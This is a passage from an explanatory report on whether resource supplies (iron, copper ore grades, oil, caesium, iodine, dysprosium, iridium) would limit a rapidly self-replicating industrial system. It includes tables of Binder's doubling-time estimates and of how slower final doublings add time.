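The Earth holds enough iron ore to build another 5 Gt of machines. Known resources exceed 800 Gt, including 190 Gt of reserves, which mines can work profitably today. An all-steel system of 5 Gt would use about 9 Gt of ore, or 5 per cent of the reserves.

Copper is scarcer. Assuming the machinery is 2 per cent copper, 5 Gt of it would contain 100 million tonnes of copper, about a tenth of reserves and a little over four years of mining at the present rate. Matching everything people have built would be much harder. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so duplicating it would take roughly as much again from reserves of 980 million tonnes.

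Mining gets more expensive long before the ore runs out. Miners take the richest deposits first, so the average copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent metal in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. Halving the grade doubles the rock that must be dug and crushed for each tonne of metal. Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the grade. In an economy twice today's size, the next copper mine would work ore of about 0.37 per cent and need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today. At five times today's size, the ore would be 0.25 per cent and the mine would need twice as much.

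At ten times today's size, the ore would contain only about 0.15 per cent copper, close to what geologists call the mineralogical barrier. Above roughly 0.1 per cent, copper sits in separate mineral grains that a mill can float off. Below that, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times the energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Motors wound with aluminium are only about 1.3 times as large and heavy.

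To see how much poorer deposits would slow growth, Binder multiplies the capital that mining needs and recalculates the fastest possible growth rate, assuming factories run wartime shifts. Converted to doubling times in months, his results are:

| Capital needed in mining | All mining | Oil and gas only | Iron, gold, silver and similar ores only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
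| As today | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 2 times | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| 5 times | 16.7 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| 10 times | 26.0 | 20.3 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| 20 times | 50.1 | 35.7 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

Metals barely affect the doubling time, because mining them takes up little of an economy's capital. Even if mining copper and similar metals needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise by two weeks. Binder expects those metals to need two to three times as much over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times. He told Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and his estimates support that for bulk metals. But the calculation changes only the capital needed for mining and assumes that new mines open on time. UNEP lists the delay between finding a deposit and bringing its ore to market among the supply risks for clean energy. That delay would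 slow a system that doubled every month far more than one that doubled every year.

Oil is the exception, because by Binder's estimate doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels left, and a fivefold expansion is impossible on known recoverable oil. Gas could last until the stock had grown eight- to tenfold, and coal much longer, though burning it at that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A seed that only had to match the world's machinery would need much less energy. The 105 EJ for 5 Gt of steel is equivalent to about 17 billion barrels, roughly 1 per cent of the remaining oil.

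On the Moon, the factory would use soil instead of ore. With the short list of 18 elements in NASA's design, it would process 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. Building 5 Gt of machinery would therefore take 225 Gt of soil, about twice the mass of material the world now extracts in a year.

### Scarce elements

Some elements that machines use only in traces could run short much sooner than iron or copper. Binder works out how much of each his solar power system would need at several sizes. Scaled to the power requirements above, the amounts in millions of tonnes are:

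| Element | Monthly doubling (28 TW) | Weekly (120 TW) | Daily (840 TW) | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.09 | 0.4 | 2.6 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 2.5 | 11 | 76 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 7 | 31 | 220 | 140 |
| Copper | 24 | 110 | 740 | 980 |
| Iron | 760 | 3,300 | 23,000 | 87,000 |

These amounts cover only the power supply, not the machines it runs. Monthly doubling would take nearly half the reserves of caesium and 40 per cent of the reserves of iodine, both for the light-absorbing layer of the film. Weekly doubling would take more than the entire reserves of each. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Both shortages look solvable, but each would need a new design or a new industry, and a system doubling every week wouldn't have time to develop either.

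Dysprosium, a rare-earth element that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, is harder to replace. It makes up only 2 to 4 per cent of such a magnet but occurs mixed with other rare earths, so getting more of it means mining 50 to 100 times its mass. Ferrite magnets, the common kind without rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, which would make motors heavier. The world also produces only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 GW of one type of hydrogen-making equipment, though another type needs none.

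### What a slower final stretch adds

Steady doubling would most likely break down near the end, when the system needs a noticeable share of the world's metal or energy. If the last few doublings take longer than the rest:

extra time = number of slow doublings × (slow doubling time − original doubling time)

Binder's economy doubles every 10.6 months, and at that speed a one-tonne seed would take 28 years to reach the mass of world industry. If mining needed five times as much capital during the last three doublings, each of them would take 16.7 months, adding a year and a half to the total. If mining needed 20 times as much, the delay would be about ten years.

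The next table shows two kinds of slowdown, each starting when the system would need all 0.7 Gt of machinery metal. In the first, every remaining doubling takes twice as long. In the second, the system never builds its own mines and smelters and keeps buying the 0.7 Gt each year, so it grows linearly.

| Doubling time at first | No slowdown | Remaining doublings take twice as long | Growth stays at 0.7 Gt a year |
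|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 years | 35 years | 36 years |
| One month | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 9.2 years |
| One week | 7.4 months | 9.2 months | 7.6 years |
| One day | 32 days | 43 days | 7.2 years |

For a system that doubles every year, the harsher case adds only about a tenth to the total. For the fast systems it adds about seven years, because 5 Gt at 0.7 Gt a year takes that long however quickly the system grew before. A system that doubled weekly would reach 19 million tonnes in less than six months, then take about seven years to add the rest. If it could buy only a tenth of the machinery metal, the rest would take about 70 years.

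A weekly doubling time therefore shortens the whole project only if mines, smelters and power stations can also double every week. If they took a year to double, and the system relied on them alone from 19 million tonnes onwards, the last eight doublings would take eight years.
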